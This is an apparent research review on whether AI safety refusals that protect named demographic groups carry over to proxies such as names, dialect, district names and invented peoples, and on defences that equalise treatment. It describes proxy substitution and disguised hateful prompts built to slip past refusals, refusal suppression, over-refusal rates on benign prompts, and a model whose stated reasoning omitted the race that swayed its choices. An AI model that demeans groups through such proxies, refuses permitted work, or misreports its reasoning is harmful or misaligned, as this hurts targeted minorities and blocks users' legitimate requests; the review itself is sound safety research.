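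Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, give another reason to expect weaker protection for an implied group. They used clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or hinted at it through a language or country of origin, and looked for neurons (individual units inside a model) linked to each signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the neurons for stated race mostly promoted words for racial groups, while those for hints mostly promoted the names of countries and regions, such as Haiti for Black patients. The two sets overlapped only partly, so a safeguard that had learned to respond to stated race might respond less to a country or language.

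Hu and colleagues then altered these neurons in cases where a model had wrongly guessed a patient's race from a hint. Altering the neurons for stated race corrected more guesses than altering those for hints. This is partly expected, because the model had to answer with the name of a race, which the stated-race neurons help produce. The experiment didn't involve refusals, and it covered only 36 wrong guesses for Qwen and 21 for Mistral.

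### Why results for names conflict

Names reduced stereotyping in Sun and colleagues' test but revealed it in Törnberg's. Llama 3 70B scored 38.5 percent, below the neutral 50, meaning it was more likely to match the negative word with the White name. Törnberg found that nearly every model judged people with Black names less favourably on several traits.

Experiments that state a person's race help to explain the difference. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, gave 29 models descriptions of job candidates that stated their qualifications and demographic traits. Aligned models chose Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones. In ten pairs of base and aligned models, matched by architecture, alignment increased the advantage for Black candidates roughly fivefold. Some of that increase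 is probably because the base models were poor at the task, since they hardly responded to qualifications either.

The table compares results for Black people across the three studies.

| How the text signals race | Task | Models | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Choosing whom to hire | 20 aligned models | Chosen 8 percent more often | Wang, Shen and Thaler |
| First name | Judging hireability | 19 models | 3.1 points higher | Törnberg |
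| First name | Judging self-discipline | 19 models | 6.0 points lower | Törnberg |
| First name | Pairing with good or bad words | Llama 3 70B | 38.5 percent negative (neutral is 50) | Sun and colleagues |
| The ambiguous word "black" | Pairing with good or bad words | Llama 3 70B | 91.4 percent negative (neutral is 50) | Sun and colleagues |
| Dialect | Judging hireability | 19 models | 30.5 points lower | Törnberg |

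In hiring, names have the same kind of effect as stated race. Models probably connect the names with a race and then apply whatever they have learned about treating that race fairly in hiring. If so, they also recognise the group when they give lower ratings for self-discipline, but may have had little training on how to judge that trait fairly. Word pairing resembles a well-known psychological test of racial bias, which could explain why Llama 3 was careful once the names made race obvious.

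A safeguard would then need the model to recognise the group, but recognition alone would not be enough. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) supports the claim that models get information about race from names, and that this information can influence their decisions. Swapping a White name for a Black one changed a model's activations much more than swapping two names from the same racial group. When the researchers added these differences to the model's activations during decisions, the difference between racial groups could turn approvals into denials, while differences within a group were much less effective.

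Whether a model refuses can depend on the task, even when every prompt names the group. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, all at the AI company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models seven kinds of task about the same groups. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23 percent of prompts that asked it to choose between groups for a position or resource, but fewer than 2 percent of those that asked it to complete a sentence. Overall, the models also refused prompts about race more often when the description was negative (13.6 percent) than when it was positive (3.4 percent). A model could therefore refuse to call one group dirty but still call another pure.

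Kumar and colleagues interpret this as alignment suppressing stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests while leaving them in place elsewhere. Their refusal figures fit that account better than their answer figures do. GPT-5.4-mini refused more often when asked to choose between groups, but when it did choose, it picked the stereotypical option every time. In sentence completion, the less obvious test, it did so only 57 percent of the time.

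The remaining differences between Sun and colleagues' study and Törnberg's are harder to resolve because the studies tested no models in common. Törnberg's only Llama model was Llama 4 Maverick. The effects of names were also small for most of the traits Törnberg tested, and only 116 of 2,964 group comparisons were statistically significant. Running both tasks on the same models and counting refusals would show how much of the conflict comes from the tasks.

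### Preferences that refusals hide

A refusal can hide a model's preference without removing it. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, tested this in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They combined 30 descriptions of people with 16 demographic categories and 10 ways of phrasing the question, giving 4,800 questions. In each, the model had to choose which of ten groups best fitted a description. Some descriptions were positive, such as a strong job candidate, some were negative, and some were neutral, such as a person who drinks water.

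Five of the models named a group for only 13 to 49 percent of the questions. After the researchers suppressed refusals, those five named a group at least 94 percent of the time, and all ten models chose some groups significantly more often than others. When asked which race a likely reoffender belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Black" 56 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected if it chose all groups equally often. It chose Americans as the strongest job candidates 91 percent of the time.

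Himelstein and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the intervention created these preferences instead of revealing them. The prompts they used to develop the intervention contained nothing about social identity. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on BBQ, an established bias test, changed little when they suppressed refusals. And in Llama 2 7B, the activations distinguished the answers the model would later prefer from the others even without the intervention.

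It is less clear how serious the preferences are. With so many questions, even a slight preference for one group's name can be statistically significant, and equal shares aren't the right answer to every question about who is most likely to do something. The neutral descriptions help with the first problem, because a model that picks the same group for drinking water as for fraud may just favour that word. Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer. The most even-handed Llama model was the oldest and smallest by one measure, but a newer one by another.

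A model may therefore already have a bias against a group it normally protects, and a substitute term that doesn't trigger a refusal could lead it to write something demeaning about that group. But Himelstein and colleagues named the groups in every question, so their results can't show whether a district's name would bring out the same bias.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model might fail to refuse a demeaning request because it doesn't internally represent the request as harmful, or because it does and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two points in the prompt and found that these failures are different. At the last word of the user's instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the whole prompt, after formatting that the user doesn't see, they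 clustered by whether the model would refuse them.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether each signal had its own effect. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answered with "No". When they shifted the activations towards those of harmful requests, the model answered that the request could cause harm, but when they shifted them towards those of refused requests, it usually still answered "No". So the refusal signal could apparently produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

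A reader of the researchers' post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal signal may be shallow and mainly produce the words that refusals usually contain. That would make it a poor guide to whether a model has learned why a request is wrong. The researchers also found that the harmfulness signal varied across risk categories, while the refusal signal was more uniform. A model may therefore reliably represent the harm in a request for a weapon but not the harm in contempt towards a group.

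The distinction matters for the imaginary district. If a request to demean its residents produces a strong harmfulness signal but no refusal, the model has the information it needs to refuse but doesn't use it. If the model represents the district only as a place, as Sun and colleagues' mechanism would predict, the harmfulness signal may be weak. *HARC* (2026), which also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable, fine-tunes models to link the two more closely. This could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

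## Tests on groups left out of training and on invented groups

A model's activations can suggest whether it has learned why a request is wrong, but its behaviour towards a group that its safety training never mentioned is more direct evidence. In a held-out test, researchers remove every example about one group from the training data, train the model on the rest, and send it harmful requests about the missing group. A model that has learned not to demean people should refuse these about as often as requests about the other groups, while one that has learned a list of names should answer them.

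Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of harmful requests about any group before training. After training on 29 groups, it refuses 90 percent of harmful requests about those groups and 60 percent about a thirtieth, held-out group. The gain is 60 percentage points for the trained groups and 30 for the held-out one, so half of the gain carried over. The test also needs harmless requests about the held-out group, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would seem to transfer perfectly.

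Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial chatbot, since only the developer controls what goes into its safety training. Researchers therefore use models they can train themselves. Even then, they remove the group only from the later training, and the pre-training data usually still contains a great deal about it.

### Hate speech classifiers

Early tests of this kind used classifiers that label posts as hate speech. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined four public datasets into ten collections, each with hate speech against one group. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection and tested it on the others, which is a harder test than leaving out a single group. The F1 score was often above 70 out of 100 when the training and test groups matched, but often below 40 when they didn't. Because 30 percent of the posts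 were hateful, a classifier that labelled every post as hate speech would have scored 46.

How well classifiers transferred from one group to another depended mainly on the kind of characteristic that defined the groups, and less on whether the groups were socially dominant or marginalised. Results for religious groups resembled one another, as did results for racial groups and for groups defined by gender or sexuality. Classifiers transferred worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. They did better between race and religion, perhaps because people who attack Muslims often confuse them with Arabs.

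If refusals follow the same pattern, leaving out one religion while training on several others is a fairly easy test, and leaving out religion altogether is a hard one. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) used both designs. On one dataset it left out Muslims but kept Christians and Jews in training, and on another it left out religion and sexuality entirely.

A classifier may transfer poorly to a new group because it tied hatefulness to the names of the groups it was trained on, or because it never saw the insults people use against the new group. Yoder and colleagues found that the most distinctive words in each collection often came from stereotypes or a history of persecution specific to the group, which supports the second explanation. Their design can't rule out the first, because the insults changed along with the targets.

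In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two. They generated about 364,000 artificial posts in which every insult and threat appeared equally often with every target. They trained Gemma 2 9B on real posts to mark threatening words. It scored 74 on real posts but only 57 on the artificial ones, although the threats in them had all appeared in its training data. Most of the errors were threats it missed in new contexts. A model trained on the artificial posts scored 76 on artificial posts and 73 on real ones.

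So a model can detect a threat in one sentence and miss the same threat when the rest of the sentence changes. However, the wording changed along with the target. In one example, the model detected a threat in a direct statement about one group but missed it in a sentence reporting what some people believe about another.

Calabrese and colleagues also built a benchmark with unfamiliar insults and with targets missing from the training data, such as pregnant women, veterans and Mongolians. Models that scored above 75 on ordinary test posts scored about 46 or 47 on these. Replacing three-quarters of the training data with artificial posts raised the scores by about 3 points. Some of the remaining gap is noise, since a check suggested only about 76 percent of the benchmark's labels were correct.

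After training on the artificial posts, however, models that first marked the parts of a post and then applied a fixed rule did worse on tests made up entirely of harmless posts. Many of these posts repeated a hateful remark in order to object to it. The models had become better at detecting hostile phrases in unfamiliar places, so they flagged more posts that only quoted such phrases.

### An image model that learned to abstain

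A more recent test measured refusals directly, though in a model that doesn't write text. SteerViT takes a photograph and a phrase such as "the red car" and produces a heatmap of where the named thing is. The heatmap's values always add up to one, so the original model had to highlight some part of the photograph even if the phrase was "the criminal". In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested it on sets of four people of different races. It picked out the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for phrases about crime than for phrases about occupations.

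They gave the model a way to decline by adding one more option to the heatmap, for pointing at nothing. If s₁ to s_N are the scores for the N patches of the image and s₀ is the score for the new option, the probability of abstaining is

p(abstain) = e^s₀ / (e^s₀ + e^s₁ + … + e^s_N)

The model learned to abstain for 102 words that named either an object missing from the picture or a personal attribute that a picture can't show, such as religion or nationality. It learned to keep answering for visible things, including occupations recognisable from a uniform. If a phrase gave no visual basis for choosing anyone, as with "the man" among four women, the model had to spread its heatmap evenly. Azizi and colleagues treated perceived race and gender as visible, so the model still answers for "the Black person". They note that the training labels set this policy and that the method would work with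 other labels.

The training used composite images of several people. The table shows how the model behaved on 4,317 ordinary photographs. A refusal means an abstention probability above 0.5.

| Words in the prompt | Number of prompts | Refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity words used in training | 5 | 99.7% | 1.000 |
| Identity words from the same benchmark but held out | 3 | 62.0% | 0.990 |
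| Identity words from outside the benchmark | 8 | 12.5% | 0.873 |
| Visible people and features, which the model should point at | 18 | 1.2% | – |

The refusal rate falls steeply as the words become less familiar, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) in the last column falls much less. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt the model should refuse has a higher abstention score than a randomly chosen prompt it should answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

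A refusal rate depends on the cut-off, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every nationality prompt had an abstention probability of 0.04 and every answerable prompt had 0.01, the AUROC would be 1, yet the model would refuse nothing at a cut-off of 0.5. The results for the eight outside words look like a milder version of this. The concept seems to have transferred to these words better than the cut-off did, since the model usually gave them higher scores than the answerable prompts, but seldom high enough to refuse.

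The 12.5 percent is one word in eight, because the model refused "the disabled person" but none of the seven words for nationality and migration, such as "the immigrant". That one success doesn't explain the good ranking. Even if "the disabled person" had a perfect AUROC of 1, the other seven would need to average about 0.855 to produce the overall figure of 0.873.

Lowering the cut-off should then recover some of the missing refusals. On the composite images, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised refusals for 15 held-out identity words from 62 to 77 percent, and the model still never refused a prompt about a visible person or occupation. Nationality words might need a much lower cut-off, at which the model could begin to refuse harmless prompts.

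The ranking may not reflect a learned concept. Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same refusal words, using only the text of the prompt, and it ranked the eight outside words better than the full model did, with an AUROC of 0.917. Much of the ranking could therefore come from the general similarity between identity words, which the model's text encoder had learned before abstention training. On the held-out words from the benchmark, which also included absent objects, the full model did much better than the text classifier, with an AUROC of 0.998 compared with 0.748.

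In a harder version of the test, Azizi and colleagues sorted a larger vocabulary into 16 categories and retrained the model without five of them. A version trained without words for nationality, politics or health ranked those words as well as the ones it had trained on (0.977 against 0.976). A version trained without words for religion, migration or economic status scored 0.897 on them. The original SteerViT, with no refusal training, scored 0.825 and 0.866 on the same two sets of words when its low confidence was counted as a sign of abstaining, so the training added little in the second case.

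Both versions also ranked the eight outside words better than the main model had, scoring 0.926 and 0.943, even though one had trained without nationality and the other without migration. They had trained on more words from more categories, and that variety may have helped more than covering the right category would have.

SteerViT's refusal is a single number with an adjustable cut-off, whereas a chatbot produces a refusal word by word. The threshold problem applies more directly to guard classifiers than to chatbots, because guard classifiers often produce a score that a company compares with a limit it chooses. The sets of words are also so small that one more refused word among the eight would have doubled the refusal rate.

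### A language model with one group left out

Held-out tests of a language model's refusals are rare. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, ran one on a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. They first had another model write 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, each a hateful statement about one of 16 groups, disguised to get past refusals. They sent these to 14 models and measured the defence rate, the share of prompts that did not produce the harmful content.

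The training used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred reply was a refusal by Google's Gemini, and the rejected one was harmful text that Llama itself had written. The training set excluded all prompts about Native Americans. On about 2,000 prompts about that group, Llama's defence rate rose from 32 to 73 percent.

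With that many prompts, a rise of 41 points is too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that training on some groups can protect another, and that a model can learn more than a list of names. Comparing the 73 percent with the rate for groups that stayed in the training set would show how much weaker the protection is for the group left out.

Brito and colleagues conclude that Llama learned a general concept of harm, but it may instead have learned to refuse anything written in the style of the training prompts, since the held-out prompts used the same kinds of disguise. Leaving out Native Americans was also a fairly easy test, because other ethnic groups remained in training. The pattern in Yoder and colleagues' classifiers suggests that leaving out disabled people would have been a harder test.

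The model may also have become more likely to refuse everything. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they included no harmless prompts and so could not measure over-refusal. In Azizi and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, declined 82 percent of prompts asking it to locate people by a sensitive attribute. That figure alone would suggest a strong safeguard, but the model also declined 51 percent of harmless prompts about plainly visible occupations.

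Brito and colleagues' tests of the 14 models offer evidence for the opposite view, that existing safety training protects groups separately. Defence rates differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups within one model, with Black people among the best protected. In the largest models, defence rates for physically disabled people were 7 to 20 points below the average. Brito and colleagues describe the attacks on different groups as identical, but they built each group's prompts from a separate set of 2,000 hateful statements, so some of the gap could come from differences in what those statements allege.

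They also argue that larger models protect groups less evenly. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, the average defence rate rose from 2 to 16 percent, while the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that increase was unavoidable, since a model that stops only 2 percent of attacks has little room for differences between groups. But the ratio of the standard deviation to the average also roughly doubled, from 0.2 to 0.39.

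The two findings are compatible, because training on a broad set of attacks may teach a small model something general even if developers' usual training has mostly protected the groups that its examples mention. One group and one small model are too few to show how far that extends. Neither experiment replaced a group's name with the name of a district.

### Groups that do not exist

An invented group can't have appeared by name in safety training, but using one makes the results harder to score, because writing a demeaning passage may be the right response when the group doesn't exist. A model should refuse to demean a real held-out group.

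In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments on language models and recorded refusals for both familiar and invented groups. One was the minimal-group experiment, in which people divide points between members of two groups that differ in something trivial. Human participants tend to favour their own group. The familiar version sorts people by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The invented version used nonsense names and assigned people by a coin flip. The prompt identified the experiment in half of the trials and presented the task as routine in the other half.

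The model was gpt-oss-120B, which sometimes declined to divide the points at all.

| Groups | Refused, experiment not named | Refused, experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Invented, by coin flip | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment raised refusals from 23 to 38 out of 160 trials for the painters' groups and lowered them from 31 to 16 out of 160 for the invented ones. Bose suggests that, for the invented groups, naming the experiment made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise.

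The standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n trials, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error is 4.4 points for the painters' groups and 3.9 for the invented ones, so each shift of 9.4 points is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because the two shifts differ by 18.8 points, or about 3.2 standard errors.

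These calculations treat all 160 trials as independent, but they were 20 runs of the same eight items. If the trials held only as much information as 80 independent ones, the shifts would be about 1.5 and 1.7 standard errors and the reversal about 2.3. Bose ran no test that accounts for the repetition and used only one scenario for each kind of group.

The comparison between the two kinds of group is more relevant to proxy substitution when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. In that case, the model's refusal rate was 5 points higher for the invented groups, a difference of only 1.2 standard errors. An invented name did not lower refusals by itself. A one-sentence description of the model's personality had a far larger effect, cutting refusals to below 5 percent in every version of the task, whether or not the personality was agreeable.

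The model apparently reacted to the idea of treating people differently by group, since dividing points insults no one and admirers of Klee are not a protected group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) gives another reason for care with this task. It tested 15 OpenAI models and found that a group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism when the model divided ten points and kept none for itself. It attributes much of that effect to the model losing nothing by the choice. The favouritism disappeared when the models had seen their group share equally.

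An earlier experiment comes closer to demeaning text. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, studied sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which make a general claim without specifying how many tigers. They wanted to know whether a language model treats such a claim as being about all, most or some members of a group. They put each of those words in front of the sentence and measured how surprising the model found the words after the verb:

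H = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word | everything before it)

Here n is the number of tokens, the units in which a model reads text, after the verb. H is low when those tokens are easy for the model to predict. If "stripes" is most predictable after "all tigers have", the model's reading is "all".

The test used positive and negative claims about real groups and about ten invented ones, whose names sounded like words for a people. The base version of Mistral 7B mostly treated negative claims as applying to all members of a group. The instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to act as an assistant, chose "all" less often and "some" more often for real groups, but still often chose "all" for invented ones. Rewording the sentence to begin with "people who are" made "some" more common for real groups, but "all" remained the most common reading for invented groups.

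Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues say this raises doubts about how well instruction tuning reduces bias when a new group is paired with a striking accusation. Training may have softened stereotypes about familiar groups without reducing the model's tendency to accept sweeping claims in general. But the study did not test the same accusations on real and invented groups. The negative claims about real groups came from a collection of offensive posts, while those about invented groups came from a separate list of twelve, many of them about violent crime. More extreme accusations could produce more readings of "all" regardless of the target.

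A model's training data also describes millions of real people who don't fit the stereotypes of their group, but the model's only information about an invented people is the sentence it is given. Bose found a similar pattern with numbers. A figure suggested in the prompt didn't affect gpt-oss-120B's estimate of a known quantity. For an invented quantity, the model gave roughly the suggested figure, which is arguably sensible without other information. The same effect may partly explain the Mistral result. That result also concerns how predictable words are, so it can't show whether the model would write or refuse a hostile passage.

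### Fiction, allegory and templates

People can ask for contempt towards an invented group for at least three purposes, and a model should not treat them alike.

In harmless fiction, a character's contempt targets nobody outside the story. For example, a novelist may need a soldier who despises the people across the river, and the scene fails if the soldier speaks of them politely. Refusing to write such a scene is over-refusal.

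A thin allegory gives the invented people a real minority's history, customs and stereotypes and changes little except the name, so the new name works as a proxy for the minority. To measure how thin the disguise is, an evaluator could remove the name and ask readers which real group the passage describes. If 80 out of 100 readers name the same minority, the text will probably affect that minority much as an open insult would. If their answers are scattered, the people are closer to a genuine invention. A model could be asked the same question about its own draft.

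Recognising a real group behind an invented one isn't enough to justify a refusal, however. Fables against persecution also need victims whom readers can recognise and villains who repeat the usual accusations. The difference is that propaganda, read as a whole, encourages readers to share the contempt, and a check for resemblance can't detect this.

The remaining purpose of requesting insults about an invented group is to produce a template for use against a real one. The text may contain no hint of any particular minority, because the user wants an insult that fits several. It could match a speech from a novel word for word, and the model can't see that the user plans to reuse it. A request for persuasive contempt with no story around it is some evidence of such a plan, but teachers of rhetoric and people who design safeguard tests make similar requests.

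Refusing a template also prevents less than refusing an allegory does. The user can write a generic insult unaided and replace a name in a word processor. If the user asks a model to make the replacement, the request involves a real group, and the model can judge the finished text. Llama failed at this step when Khorramrouz and Levy had it redirect its own insults. The case for refusing earlier is strongest when the user wants a large volume of polished material, which would take much longer to write by hand.

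Bose's coin-flip groups and the peoples invented by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues don't correspond to any of these purposes. A closer test would place the same hostile passage in a story, in a transparent allegory and on its own, and count refusals for each. If a model wrote the story but refused the allegory, that would show that its refusals depended on whom the text was about, because neither version would name a real group. The passage on its own would be hard to score until the developer decided whether the model should write it.

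## Defences that equalise treatment across groups

A developer who finds that a model refuses to insult some groups but not others can train it to respond the same way whichever group a request names. The usual methods use counterfactual swaps for training as well as testing. They began with classifiers that label online comments as toxic, the forerunners of guard classifiers. Their original purpose was to stop these classifiers from flagging harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, not to catch more insults.

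### Balancing the examples

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

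Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and looked for those with a higher share of toxic examples than the dataset as a whole. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring each affected term's share down to the dataset average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short.

To measure the effect, they put each term into the same set of template sentences and compared how often the classifier wrongly flagged the harmless ones. The variation between terms fell by 29 percent. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, the variation rose by 5 percent, so the improvement came from the content of the passages rather than the extra data. The classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.959 compared with 0.960.

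Balancing removes a misleading clue, but it doesn't teach the classifier to give two versions of a sentence the same score. Counterfactual augmentation is meant to teach this by adding copies of training comments with the group swapped and the label unchanged. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), it reduced the average difference in score between a harmless comment and its swapped versions only from 0.140 to 0.127.

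### A penalty for unequal scores

Garg and colleagues got much better results from counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the classifier during training whenever a swap changes its output. Training minimises

L = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a comment, y is its correct label and x′ is the same comment naming a different group. J is the task loss, which measures how wrong the toxicity score f(x) is. The logit g(x) is that score converted from a probability p to the unbounded scale ln(p/(1 − p)). The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

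Their original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The logits, 3.89 and −3.89, differ by 7.78. Each sentence is the other's swap, so the penalty counts this difference twice and comes to 15.57 with λ = 1. Both sentences are harmless, so the task loss for each is −ln(1 − f), which is 3.91 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

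| Scores for the two sentences | Task loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 3.93 | 15.57 | 19.50 |
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 7.82 | 0 | 7.82 |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The penalty is zero when the scores match, even if both are wrong. Only the task loss makes a score of 0.14 better than one of 0.98. A developer who applied the penalty to a chatbot's refusals would still have to train the chatbot on which requests to refuse.

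Garg and colleagues' classifier scored both sentences 0.14 when they set λ to 5. Across the 35 terms they used in training, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002.

### Groups missing from the list

The penalty needs a swapped sentence, x′, which a program makes by replacing terms from a list. A comment with no listed term has no x′, so the penalty doesn't apply. Garg and colleagues measured the consequences by leaving some identity terms out of training. They also tested "blindness", which replaces every listed term with the same placeholder.

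| Method | Average gap, trained terms | Average gap, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing removed nearly all of the gap for terms on the list, but only about a sixth of it for held-out terms. Blindness left the gap for held-out terms almost unchanged, and in one case it created a new gap. With blindness, "Some people are gay" received a toxicity score of 0.61, as did the same sentence with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim", but the version with "Christian", which was not on the list, scored 0.16.

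A developer could extend the list with regions, nationalities and made-up names. This would add little computing time, because Garg and colleagues sampled only one swap per comment at each step. The longer list would probably deal with requests that replace a minority's name with a listed region. Made-up names might help against a wider range of substitutions if the program generated new ones throughout training, since the model couldn't memorise them and might learn to judge the rest of the sentence. This last point is a guess, because Garg and colleagues used only a fixed list of real terms.

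A longer list would still miss several kinds of proxy. Some place names refer to a minority only in one city, and a user can describe the residents without naming the place. Surnames are easy to swap, but changing dialect means rewriting the whole sentence.

Some of the new swaps would also be wrong. Replacing one country with another can turn a true report about a war into a false accusation. If the list treated invented peoples like real ones, the model would have to either refuse a novelist's scene about imaginary neighbours or become more willing to insult real people. A developer who trains with a list must decide which pairs should get equal answers, and the right choice can depend on the rest of the request.

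### Editing the model's representation of race

Another approach changes how the model uses information about a group, however it got that information. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, using real résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which warned the model not to favour historically disadvantaged groups or discriminate against them.

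The instructions worked when the prompt contained little else. The gap between Black and White applicants' interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, office locations and description of its culture. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

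Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models:

1. They ran each model on texts about Black people and texts about White people, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
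2. They used the difference between the two averages to define a direction, u, associated with race.
3. They found the midpoint, b, between the groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint and left everything else unchanged.

They did the same for gender. For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the original activations and v·u is their position along u. Suppose the average position is 3 for texts about White people and 1 for texts about Black people, so that b is 2. A résumé at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so that both end at 2. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

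The edit also worked when race was only implied. Karvonen and Marks removed applicants' names and added membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference, even though the texts used to find the race direction signalled race through names. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but a direction derived from unrelated texts about race would probably not remove an effect of prestige.

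An edit made with one kind of signal also worked for another, which is an advantage over a word list. If a model connects the imaginary district with its minority, the same method might keep the district's name from influencing a hiring decision, even if nobody had listed it.

The edit had side effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma 3 and by 3.7 for the smaller one. The smaller Gemma 3 also became more lenient, accepting 67 percent of applicants in the realistic setting, up from 53.5 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain a 13.5-point rise, because closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group would lift the average by only 6 points.

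The method still needs a list of groups, though not a list of words. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on Black and White applicants and on men and women, and each further group would need its own examples and direction.

Removing a model's representation of race may also be unsuitable for refusals. An employer wants a model to ignore race, but a model asked to demean the district's residents has to recognise that they belong to a minority in order to refuse. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by adding a representation of race rather than removing one. Karvonen and Marks did not test how their edit affects refusals.

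### The cost in refused requests

A defence can equalise refusals by raising every group to the level of the most protected one. If the model already refuses some harmless requests about that group, as Llama 3.1 8B did with requests about Jews, it will then refuse similar requests about the other groups too.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known test for this problem, with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Some ask about real forms of discrimination against nonsensical targets, such as why white grapes shouldn't have children, and others ask about nonsensical discrimination against real groups. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 76 percent of the questions about nonsensical targets and 40 percent of those about real groups. GPT-4 partly refused 8 percent of the first kind and none of the second. There were only 25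 questions of each kind, but nonsensical targets can't be harmed, so Llama 2 was evidently reacting to the wording. Training on a list of made-up names could encourage the same mistake unless it also included harmless requests containing those names.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts as 80,000 safe ones. Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

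Both tests have become fairly easy for recent models, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic suites as close to saturated. The hardest part of OR-Bench is still difficult, however. Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 percent of those prompts, and a separate Anthropic classifier blocked another 17.4 percent. The classifier therefore caused about three-quarters of the failures, which retraining the model alone would not fix. Over-refusal can be much worse in other subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of benign prompts about biological research.

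Defenders of equal treatment can argue that it doesn't require extra refusals. Dixon and colleagues reduced false alarms, and Garg and colleagues' classifier became better at recognising harmless comments. In both cases, training lowered the scores of terms that the classifier had wrongly associated with toxicity.

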